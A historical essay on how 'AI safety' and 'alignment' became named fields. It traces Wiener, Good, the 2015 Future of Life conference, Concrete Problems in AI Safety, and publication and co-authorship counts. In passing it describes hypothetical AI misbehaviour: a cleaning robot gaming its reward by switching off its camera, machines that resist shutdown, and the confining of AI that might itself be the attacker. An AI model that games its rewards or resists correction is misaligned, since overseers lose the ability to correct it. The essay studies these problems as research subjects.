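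The event's title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". A week later, Galef (2015) described its goal in *AI Conference* as finding research that would maximise AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls, without using the word "safety". The institute's page with "AI safety" in its title dates from October. But an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article lists a reference with the same title, retrieved on 19 January 2015, so the organisers had probably adopted the label within weeks of the event.

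The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) suggest that only some of the group had adopted the name "AI safety". Wallach's biography gives four other names for the field he and Allen had mapped in 2009: machine ethics, machine morality, computational morality and friendly AI. Bostrom's biography uses "AI safety" for a subject he had pioneered.

The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* called the conference a landmark and welcomed "AI risk concerns going mainstream". The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that an open letter supporting research on robust and beneficial AI had collected more than 8,000 signatures and that Elon Musk had given $10 million for grants.

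The letter was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that even if superhuman machines were unlikely, a non-negligible chance of them justified a modest amount of research, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. They also quoted an earlier AAAI panel whose members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how to keep complex systems predictable. Both Yudkowsky and researchers who found his fears far-fetched could therefore support this research programme.

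### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues grouped the computer science research under four headings and used the same four for both the near future and the long term. Their citations show where the material came from.

| Heading | Question | Near-term material | Long-term material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Formal verification, such as the seL4 operating-system core | MIRI's work on machines that modify themselves |
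| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Software engineering, with some machine ethics | Bostrom and MIRI on giving machines human values |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Computer security | Confining an AI that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Research on how people supervise automated vehicles and weapons | The existential-risk community's work on machines that resist shutdown |

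A verified machine can still do harm if its designers asked for the wrong thing. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If it collects 100 grams, then tips them out and collects them again nine times, it has cleaned up a kilogram, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass.

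The engineers supplied most of the near-term material and the existential-risk community most of the long-term material. Putting both under one heading made them look like early and late stages of the same work, which was only partly true. Engineers can check the seL4 operating-system kernel against a fixed specification, but as Russell and colleagues acknowledged, verifying a machine that rewrites itself runs into the limits on what a formal system can prove about itself.

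Machine ethics had a smaller place, mainly under law and ethics, in the question of how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. For powerful machines, Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write out human values explicitly, as machine ethicists had tried to do. They suggested that a machine might instead infer people's preferences by watching what they do.

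The missing lineage was fairness and accountability research. The document has entries on privacy and unemployment but none on discrimination by automated systems. It mentions race, class and gender once, in a warning that automation might widen income gaps along those lines. Barocas and Hardt had held their first workshop only a month before the conference, and neither is in the group photograph. The organisers may not have known about such a new field.

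Yampolskiy, at least, treated discrimination as part of the subject he claimed to have named. His 2016 list of AI failures, written with Spellchecker, includes image software that labelled black people as gorillas and a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist". He treated these cases mainly as warnings of worse failures from more general machines.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

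In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned the subject into a list of experiments that machine learning researchers could start at once. Good evidence links the paper to the Puerto Rico conference. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended, and one of the grants that followed supported Christiano's work.

They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

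- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
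- Distributional shift: it has never seen a pet before, so it washes one with soap.

The first two problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong goal. In the third, they know the right goal but lack the resources to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. In the last two, the goal is right, but the robot does harm while it learns or because its training didn't prepare it for a new place.

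Side effects show why general solutions are difficult. Designers can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else it might damage. Suppose they instead deduct a point for every object that is not where it was when the robot started work. If a person then takes three books off a shelf, the robot can regain three points by putting them back, whatever the person wants.

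The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. The books would have moved anyway, so the robot loses no points. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, because letting go could cause serious damage.

Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as very little influence, since the robot can only press it or not. The robot might also break the vase at once so that it no longer has the power to break it later.

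### Why they wrote about accidents

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where designers had an objective in mind but their system produced harmful and unexpected results. They wrote that discussion of extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal, could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They preferred to start with practical problems in current systems, which they expected to matter more as AI became more capable.

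The definition left out harm that people cause deliberately with AI and harm that designers expect or accept. COMPAS produced unequal error rates while meeting the standard its maker defended, so on this definition it was hardly an accident. The face-analysis errors in *Gender Shades* are less clear, because they could count as distributional shift if the programs had learned mostly from photographs of light-skinned people. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, but they listed it with privacy, security, misuse, transparency and policy as a related topic outside their five problems.

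They drew much of their material on exploration and unfamiliar data from existing research on robustness and control. They praised engineers for formally verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that such proofs were often infeasible for modern machine learning. Their survey of related communities does not mention cybernetics or machine ethics.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes the "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own. Yet one of the paper's problems, reward hacking, is a broader version of "wireheading", a problem MIRI had studied in which a machine interferes with its own reward signal. The paper also cited the community's work on machines that have little impact and on machines that let people shut them down. It credited the sources of these ideas, unlike the scientists who took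 up phrenologists' ideas but left out George Combe.

### The five problems and real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems against real failures. Inioluwa Deborah Raji had worked on the face-recognition audits, and Dobbe had trained in systems and control, so their critique combines fairness research with system safety.

For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, whose makers test them on public roads and learn from the results. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. The driver in Tesla's 2016 Florida crash could likewise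 have overridden the car at any moment, but he had come to rely on it too much to be ready.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A class action accused Netflix of exposing customers' private records. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may foresee such harms and accept the risk to other people for its own benefit. They add that building AI can do harm before anyone uses it, for example to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

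Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles, and Watson's advice was often too general to help doctors. In 2018 US regulators approved a new drug after tests on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Experts then revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The example illustrates the problem well. Raji and Dobbe also imply that it explains why the Houston centre gave up on Watson, but their own source reported the break in 2017, the year before the drug was approved.

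They conclude that researchers should study errors in engineering practice, check their ideas against real cases, and let the people affected help decide what safety requires.

Amodei and colleagues could reply that they set out to list technical problems, not to explain every accident, and that they had supported work on policy. They could also object to the choice of cases. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian in an unusual place, and Tesla's missed the truck. Neither car crashed because it was trying a risky new action. Both failures look more like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not test.

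That reply defends the list but doesn't address the investigators' point. Better recognition might have saved both lives, and so might managers who checked on their drivers. A researcher who looks only for faults in the goal or the training will think of improving recognition but overlook the need to supervise drivers.

### How "safety" and "alignment" changed

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, cites *Concrete Problems* as an example of his community seeking legitimacy by broadening the meaning of "safety". He is well placed to know, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on the paper. They said they avoided extreme scenarios for the sake of precision, but they could have wanted legitimacy too.

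Not everyone kept to the broad meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper but defines AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence. Krueger says that people now often use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, though the term also covers other concerns. He adds that opponents of AI safety have linked it with "wokeness", which has led some people to prefer "AI security".

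Fearnley and Habli start with engineers' concern for health, property and the environment, and treat extinction as a later addition. Krueger describes the reverse, in which a community started out worried about extinction and concerns about self-driving cars were added later. Fearnley and Habli are right about the older word "safety", while Krueger's account fits how his own community used the phrase "AI safety".

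"Alignment" began as a narrower term than "AI safety". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to "the value alignment problem", a phrase Stuart Russell used in a November 2014 essay. Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016. It spread further in 2018 through a newsletter and the new Alignment Forum. In his 2021 thesis, Krueger wrote that it had become more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on existential risk.

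Language models then gave the word "alignment" an everyday use. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate words but did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user could type a list of fruits with their French names, ending with "apple" and a blank, and the model would probably fill in "pomme". Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into products that did what people asked. Many researchers came to use "alignment" for that work, which had nothing to do with extinction. One recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

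The newer meaning hides some differences. Neither failure nor good behaviour proves whether a model has the right goals. For example, a model will mistranslate a word it has never learned, however much it "wants" to help. People also disagree about whether alignment includes choosing the goals. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates the ability to aim an AI at a goal from the choice of a good one, and reports that informal Twitter polls split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" means. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant prefers "AGI existential safety" for the broader aim of making the arrival of general AI go well.

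Krueger worries most that all these confusions make AI seem safer than it is. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, the company means that the model seems aligned to it, not that anyone has proved it.

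## Whether later researchers inherited the early warnings or rediscovered them

Stuart Russell, whose phrase "the value alignment problem" gave the field one of its names, has illustrated that problem in talks with a sentence from Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay. This makes Wiener look like the start of a tradition that Russell continued. Freethink writes that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" later worriers. But an earlier warning does not necessarily influence later researchers.

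In the late 1980s, John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, wrote that "actual influences depend on what is actually read", a useful rule for telling inheritance from rediscovery. He was reviewing *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field's history and culture, in which one contributor had credited several earlier thinkers with influencing the pioneers of AI. McCarthy had once asked, on a historical panel, who had read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence early in their work on AI. No one said they had, although their work resembled Turing's closely enough to suggest that he had influenced them.

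McCarthy advised historians to check which papers the pioneers cited and to read old grant proposals and referees' reports. Shared teachers, shared meetings and borrowed techniques would also be evidence of influence.

### McCarthy's break with cybernetics

The case that later researchers inherited Wiener's warnings is weak from the start, because McCarthy set out to avoid him. McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. In the review, he says he chose the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Marvin Minsky, who also took part in the project, knew Wiener personally. He told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas.

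McCarthy wrote this some thirty years later, and founders have reason to present their field as a new start, but historians describe much the same split. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* describes early AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support. AI's leaders then "drew firm boundaries" to exclude some topics inherited from cybernetics. McCarthy, Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon founded the three leading American centres for AI, and they were four of the eleven winners in the first decade of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. All four came to favour programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules. Newell recalled that researchers who preferred continuous systems, as the cyberneticians had, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while the AI researchers went to computer science.

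Some connections survived the split. Minsky named Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts as influences, and their mathematical model of the neuron was central to cybernetics. Early research on neural networks was also part of cybernetics. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, but today's AI consists almost entirely of them. The technology therefore draws more on cybernetics than its name suggests, though this does not show that later researchers inherited Wiener's warning.

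The warning was not hard to find, since Wiener had published it in *Science*, one of the world's most widely read scientific journals.

### The rediscovery of 2013

The existential-risk community had good reason to look for predecessors, but it was slow to notice Wiener. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) cited very little earlier work, although Waldrop, Weld and Etzioni, and Gordon had published on related problems by then. In January 2006 he still wrote that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite".

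Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, posted in March 2012, runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993 and has no entry for Wiener. Muehlhauser had at least seen Wiener's name, because in a comment the same day he quoted a 1974 paper, "Can Robots Be Moral?", which discusses Wiener's "slave paradox", the difficulty of wanting a machine to be both independent and subservient.

The next year Muehlhauser asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to find out how well people had planned for events decades away. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) reproduces their emails, which show how Wiener came up. Sinick had been reading Kaj Sotala's *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, which opens with a quotation from Wiener. On 1 July he asked whether he should look into the 1960 essay. Muehlhauser agreed, calling Wiener "clearly one of the first people writing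 about the problem". He added that Yudkowsky would have been proud of Wiener's remark about machines doing what people ask for instead of what they should have asked for.

That remark comes from the newspaper article Wiener drafted in 1949. *The New York Times* finally printed a long extract six weeks before the email, as John Markoff's *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013) and Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* report. Muehlhauser had probably seen the remark there or in other coverage of the discovery. If so, the words that reminded him most of Yudkowsky had only just been published.

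Sinick's LessWrong post compared Wiener's 1960 essay with Yudkowsky's work. He also saw a parallel between the essay and a debate on the forum about whether people would build AI as a tool or as an agent. If the forum's members had learned these ideas from Wiener, the overlap would hardly have struck him.

Sinick did not investigate deeply. On 22 July he told Muehlhauser that the essay's predictions were too vague to check and that he could not find anything Wiener had written on the subject afterwards. He had missed Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* His case study, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, therefore judged Wiener mainly on his forecast about jobs. Sinick noted that unemployment in the United States had been around 6 per cent when Wiener wrote and around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with 20 per cent in the Great Depression. He called the forecast naive and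 thought Wiener had relied too much on a single argument. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), which misspelled Wiener's name as "Weiner" throughout, repeated this judgment.

Some readers of the case study defended Wiener. One argued that Wiener was writing about machines able to do any job an average person could do, which did not yet exist, so events had not proved him wrong. Sinick had also told Muehlhauser that Wiener did not seem to have changed his views much in response to evidence. When a reader asked what evidence he meant, Sinick could not remember. In fact, Wiener had grown more worried about machines between 1952 and 1960.

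MIRI treated Wiener as a test case in forecasting rather than as the source of its own ideas. Its other test cases included Svante Arrhenius's climate predictions and the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*.

Much of the community's early discussion took place on the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991, and Muehlhauser notes that subscribers had agreed to keep the early posts private. Someone may have recommended Wiener there without leaving a public record. Even so, the people running Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and 2013 seem to have known little about him.

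### Russell's quotation

Russell probably did more than anyone else to bring Wiener into current alignment research. In his slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, a talk in a 2016 series at MIRI, he put Wiener's sentence about purpose under the heading "Value misalignment" and also credited King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, from January 2017, add a warning from Turing. Both talks end with a second passage from Wiener's essay, so Russell had read more of the essay than the famous sentence.

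Russell's slides quote Wiener without his explanation that people cannot interfere because the machine acts too fast and irrevocably. In at least one later talk, Russell quoted only the second half of Wiener's sentence, leaving out the condition that people cannot interrupt the machine.

Wiener's name also gives the argument authority. One slide answers the charge that people who worry about AI are Luddites with the question of whether Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Elon Musk are Luddites.

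The rest of Russell's argument came from elsewhere. His slides include a point Omohundro had developed, that a machine with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on. Wiener advised people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Russell instead proposes a machine that is unsure of the purpose and learns about it from people's behaviour.

Suppose a robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets its owner decide, and she can tell a good plan from a bad one, she will allow only a good plan, so the average is 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave her off switch alone.

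Russell and his colleagues built this approach partly on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behavior. The slides do not trace that method to Wiener. The slides cannot show when Russell first read the essay, but he seems to have used Wiener to introduce an argument he had built from newer material.

### Links that did exist

I. J. Good is the best evidence that the existential-risk community inherited something from cybernetics. He and Turing belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club where British cyberneticians met from 1949. Good first described an explosion of ever better machines in a 1959 lecture on "perceptrons and other automata". Perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, and automata were both subjects that cyberneticians studied. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann, who had worked with Wiener's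 circle, said that machines above a certain level of complexity could build more complex ones in an "explosive" process. The similar wording does not prove that Good took the idea from von Neumann.

The later steps are much clearer. Vinge quoted Good at length, and Yudkowsky chose his life's work after reading Vinge. The community therefore inherited the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, who was close to cybernetics, but this does not explain where it got its argument about badly chosen goals.

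That argument may have come partly through Minsky. In 1984 he wrote an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, warning that people risk accidents when they let a servant decide how to grant their wishes. He mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used in 1960. Shared examples are better evidence of influence than a shared theme, but these are two of the best-known stories about wishes that go wrong, and Minsky said Wiener had not influenced him.

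Control engineering more clearly influenced reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to plan a series of actions by calculating the value of each situation from the reward it brings and the value of the situation that follows. Suppose a robot earns nothing for its next step and 10 for the step after, and it discounts the later reward by a tenth. Its present situation is then worth 9. Reinforcement learning researchers also count Samuel's checkers program, which alarmed Wiener, as an early example of their methods.

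Wang and colleagues saw a resemblance between cybernetics and the training of language models on human ratings. The resemblance has some historical basis, because developers use reinforcement learning for this training. But Bellman's calculation takes the rewards as given. Russell's slides list control theory among several fields, including AI and economics, that assume someone outside the system has already specified the goal. AI researchers thus inherited a method for pursuing goals without Wiener's doubts about choosing them.

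### The other lineages

Terrell Ward Bynum calls Wiener the founder of computer ethics, but his own history suggests that the field grew mostly without Wiener. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000), he says the subject was little developed until the mid-1960s, when people began to worry about computer crime and government invasions of privacy. The links that show influence start with Walter Maner, who came up with the name "computer ethics" in 1976 while teaching medical ethics, after noticing that computers raised new problems in some cases. Maner inspired Bynum at a workshop in 1978. In 1985 Bynum published a prize-winning essay by James Moor, who later classified ethical agents for machine ethics.

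Machine ethicists had early contact with people who worried about superintelligence. Bostrom took part in the workshops that began in Baden-Baden in 2002. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) to the Andersons' symposium. He cited Vinge and called for a public movement to regulate the motives of superintelligent machines. He wanted the machines to value everyone's long-term happiness and to help the least happy people most.

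Critics in online discussions had objected that a machine told to value expressions of happiness might make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that it was absurd to expect a superintelligent machine to be worse than humans at recognising people. But a machine could tell dolls from people and still make the dolls, if they satisfied the goal it had actually learned.

Yampolskiy and Fox later published their criticism of machine ethics in a journal issue on the subject. The two groups clearly knew of each other, but there is little sign that the existential-risk community took its methods from machine ethics.

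The evidence of inheritance is better for verification, because Yampolskiy cited Gordon's proofs about learning agents. But he cited them more than ten years after Yudkowsky founded his institute, so the citation is evidence that the field adopted an older method after it had begun. The same is true of model cards from fairness research, which OpenAI acknowledged in 2023.

Fairness researchers also rediscovered work from their own past, including Nancy Cole's 1973 definition of a fair test.

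| Earlier work | Best evidence of a link to later AI safety research | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's warning about purpose | Quotations, mostly from 2013 onwards | Rediscovery |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky read Vinge | Inheritance |
| Control engineering | The mathematics of reinforcement learning | Inheritance of methods |
| Machine ethics | Shared meetings and critical citations | Contact, with little borrowing |
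| Formal verification | Yampolskiy's citations of Gordon | Later borrowing |
| Fairness research | OpenAI's acknowledgement of model cards | Later borrowing |

### What a rediscovery is worth

If later researchers worked out Wiener's argument for themselves, he still deserves credit for publishing it early, but he has a much weaker claim to have founded their field. Their independent agreement may also add a little evidence for the argument, which simply repeating Wiener would not.

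How much independent rediscovery supports an argument depends on how tempting the argument would be if it were wrong. Suppose a careful person who thinks about the problem has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the argument if it is sound and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. One person's acceptance multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 2.5, and a second, independent acceptance raises the multiplier to 6.25. If a third person independently rejects the argument, the multiplier falls to about 3.9, because the chance of rejection is 50 per cent if the argument is sound and 80 per cent if it is not.

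Historians who collect early warnings can easily leave out the rejections. One reader told Muehlhauser that his timeline was "cherry picked" and left out sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener would have been a good answer, but the timeline omitted Wiener, so it was unlikely to include Samuel's reply.

The discoveries may not have been fully independent either. Wiener, Minsky and Russell all used old stories about wishes, and Yudkowsky grew up reading science fiction. If such stories make people overestimate the danger, several people could make the same mistake without reading one another's work.

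Pessimists Archive sees the repeated warnings as a pattern of false alarms and notes that neither Butler's prophecies nor Wiener's came true. A reader replied that the long history of such concerns suggests they are well grounded, and that nobody had come close to building such machines before. The reader has a point about machines that did not yet exist, but repeating a forecast of their arrival cannot make it more accurate. Repetition better supports the simpler claim that a machine may pursue the goal people gave it and not the one they meant, though anyone can check the reasoning behind that claim without counting how many people agreed with it.

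People who rediscover an argument may also miss the rest of the original work. Muehlhauser said he had hoped his search of the early literature would turn up a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but it had not. His timeline omitted Wiener's essay, which discusses an operator who has a working off switch but does not know when to use it. The existential-risk community's shutdown-button example is about whether the machine will let people press the button, not how they would know that they should.

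## What counts as AI safety research, and what the publication record shows

In 1994, six years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, Weld and Etzioni published work on keeping software agents from deleting files. That work counts as earlier AI safety research if the field covers any harm from an AI system, but not if it covers only catastrophes. Publication records can't settle such disputes until people agree on what the field includes.

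### A broad definition and two narrower ones

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception. A project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. Neither the size of the harm nor the method matters. Under this definition, an audit of a face-analysis program and a philosopher's paper on whether machines would seek power are both safety research.

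Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often talk and act as if a narrower one were true. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, began with accidents, misuse and other harm, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. The Engineering Conception is narrower in a different way, because it includes only work that uses safety engineers' methods.

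Each definition gives a different set of people a claim to have founded the field.

| What AI safety covers | Examples of what it includes | Examples of what it leaves out | Lineage it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work aimed at reducing harm from AI | Wiener's essay, *Gender Shades*, the shutdown problem | Work on justice or power that does not aim to reduce harm | None in particular |
| Catastrophic harm from future AI | Good's and Vinge's warnings, Yudkowsky's institute | Weld and Etzioni, *Gender Shades* | The existential-risk community |
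| Safety engineering applied to AI | Hazard analysis of self-driving cars | Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, most proposals for laws | Safety engineering |

Choosing either of the two narrower definitions largely determines who founded the field, before anyone compares dates. The broad definition leaves the question open but makes the answer less interesting, because a great many people have tried to prevent machines from causing harm.

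Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should adopt the broad definition because it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and because it would help reduce harm. They do not claim that it describes how people talk. In support of the first reason, they observe that most technical safety research tests existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. A language model gives out bomb-making instructions and produces hate speech for the same reason, since its training text contained both. In support of the second, they imagine two papers that report similar experiments, only one of which mentions future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper readily counts as safety research, so the definition rewards researchers who already share the existential-risk community's outlook.

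One objection to the broad definition is that it includes so much that it is trivial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it excludes a good deal, including work on who may legitimately hold power and on how AI could improve political representation. More surprisingly, they say it also excludes much of the work on accountability, because accountability proposals aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. That would be awkward for a definition meant to welcome fairness and accountability researchers. It is also hard to separate justice for past harms from prevention in practice, because a company that has to pay for one harm has a reason to prevent the next.

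Another objection is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it did the most to reduce harm, it would still come first, though they suspect that it would not. Their reply is too easy because they compare an ideal community, which ranks every project on its merits, with two communities that have restricted themselves. Real researchers cannot measure how much harm a project will prevent, especially when the harm has never happened, and they may drift towards harms they can count. A separate field might protect work on rare disasters from that drift. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for treating all these projects as parts of one subject, but a weaker case for giving them one set of priorities.

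### What a search for "safe", "robust" and "align" finds

Counting safety papers requires turning a definition of safety into a search. For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large scholarly databases for words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then narrowed the results with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. This produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 by snowballing, following links from 11 influential papers to related work. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, lacked a clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

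A program that maps which terms appear together grouped them into four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, including terms about trust, health and accountability. Another covered reinforcement learning under constraints, in which an agent must learn without doing anything forbidden. A third covered supervised learning, mostly programs that sort things into categories. The last covered attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

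Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes training a classifier on photographs when some labels are wrong. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers the existential-risk community's central problems: whether a machine will let people correct it and what happens when it can rewrite its own code.

The search terms help explain that order, since statisticians and engineers call any method "robust" if it copes with bad data. The terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "catastrophe". Screening for a safety motive removed some irrelevant papers but could not recover relevant ones the search had missed. The rule against narrow uses would also tend to exclude an audit of one court's risk score, the kind of evidence fairness researchers value most.

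Relying mainly on peer-reviewed work also favours engineers, because the existential-risk community published so much elsewhere. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out as a preprint. The review could find such work only through snowballing, which supplied about 4 per cent of the papers considered.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also misses recent work, because they stopped searching on 1 November 2023. *Whose Safety?*, which uses a narrower definition, counts 2,182 safety papers at ten major conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 1,862 date from 2024 or 2025, so at least 85 per cent appeared after the review's cut-off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the cut-off and the missing preprints. Their review is good evidence that many peer-reviewed papers on safe AI deal with ordinary reliability, but it cannot show what share of the whole field those papers make up.

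An older count, by Juric, Sandic and Brcic in *AI safety* (2020), used a much wider definition. They treated AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety, and searched for fairness and privacy as well. They found that the number of papers on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003, so by their definition people were publishing safety papers years before Yampolskiy proposed the name. They adjusted each search until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results was relevant, which limited the number of irrelevant papers in the count but didn't show how many relevant ones the search had missed. They also note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research, for security reasons, so the count could not include that work.

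*Whose Safety?* instead defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This work addresses roughly the same dangers as AI companies' safety frameworks. Social bias usually counts as ethics, and ordinary robustness has a separate class. A language model sorted 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), when they overtook ethics papers (1,213).

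Even under this definition, few of the papers are directly about catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, biological weapons, tests for dangerous abilities, or controlling AI systems that may resist. That figure understates how much safety researchers study such dangers. It excludes 113 papers on scalable oversight and 37 on the theory of agents, both long-standing interests of the existential-risk community. AI companies also publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities in their own reports, which a count of conference papers misses.

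None of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities. *Whose Safety?* concedes that its definition contributes to results like this one by classifying most work on racial bias as ethics. It therefore adds a check that does not depend on that classification. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is better evidence of a real division because the researchers chose their own terms.

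### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the division between AI safety and AI ethics research through co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their main measure is homophily, which here means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field.

Homophily is the share of co-authorship links that stay within a field. In an example network of six people, Ana, Ben and Cal study safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay study ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Eli has written with Dee and with Fay, which makes two more. The only link between the fields is a paper by Cal and Dee. Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 83 per cent. If the six field labels were assigned at random, it would average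 40 per cent.

The real network gives almost the same figure, 83.1 per cent. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2 per cent. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels many times and found that chance would very rarely produce this much separation.

The paper describes the 83.1 per cent as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This is puzzling because its own table, which leaves out people with only one paper, classes 2,328 of the remaining 4,564 authors (51 per cent) as mixed, meaning that they belong to neither exclusive group.

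The treatment of mixed authors can change the result a great deal. Adding Gia and Hal, who have each published on both subjects, to the small network brings it to 11 links. Gia has written with Ana and Dee, Hal has written with Cal and Fay, and Gia and Hal have written together.

| Treatment of Gia and Hal | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Count Gia as safety and Hal as ethics | 7 of 11 | 64% |
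| Make "mixed" a third group | 6 of 11 | 55% |

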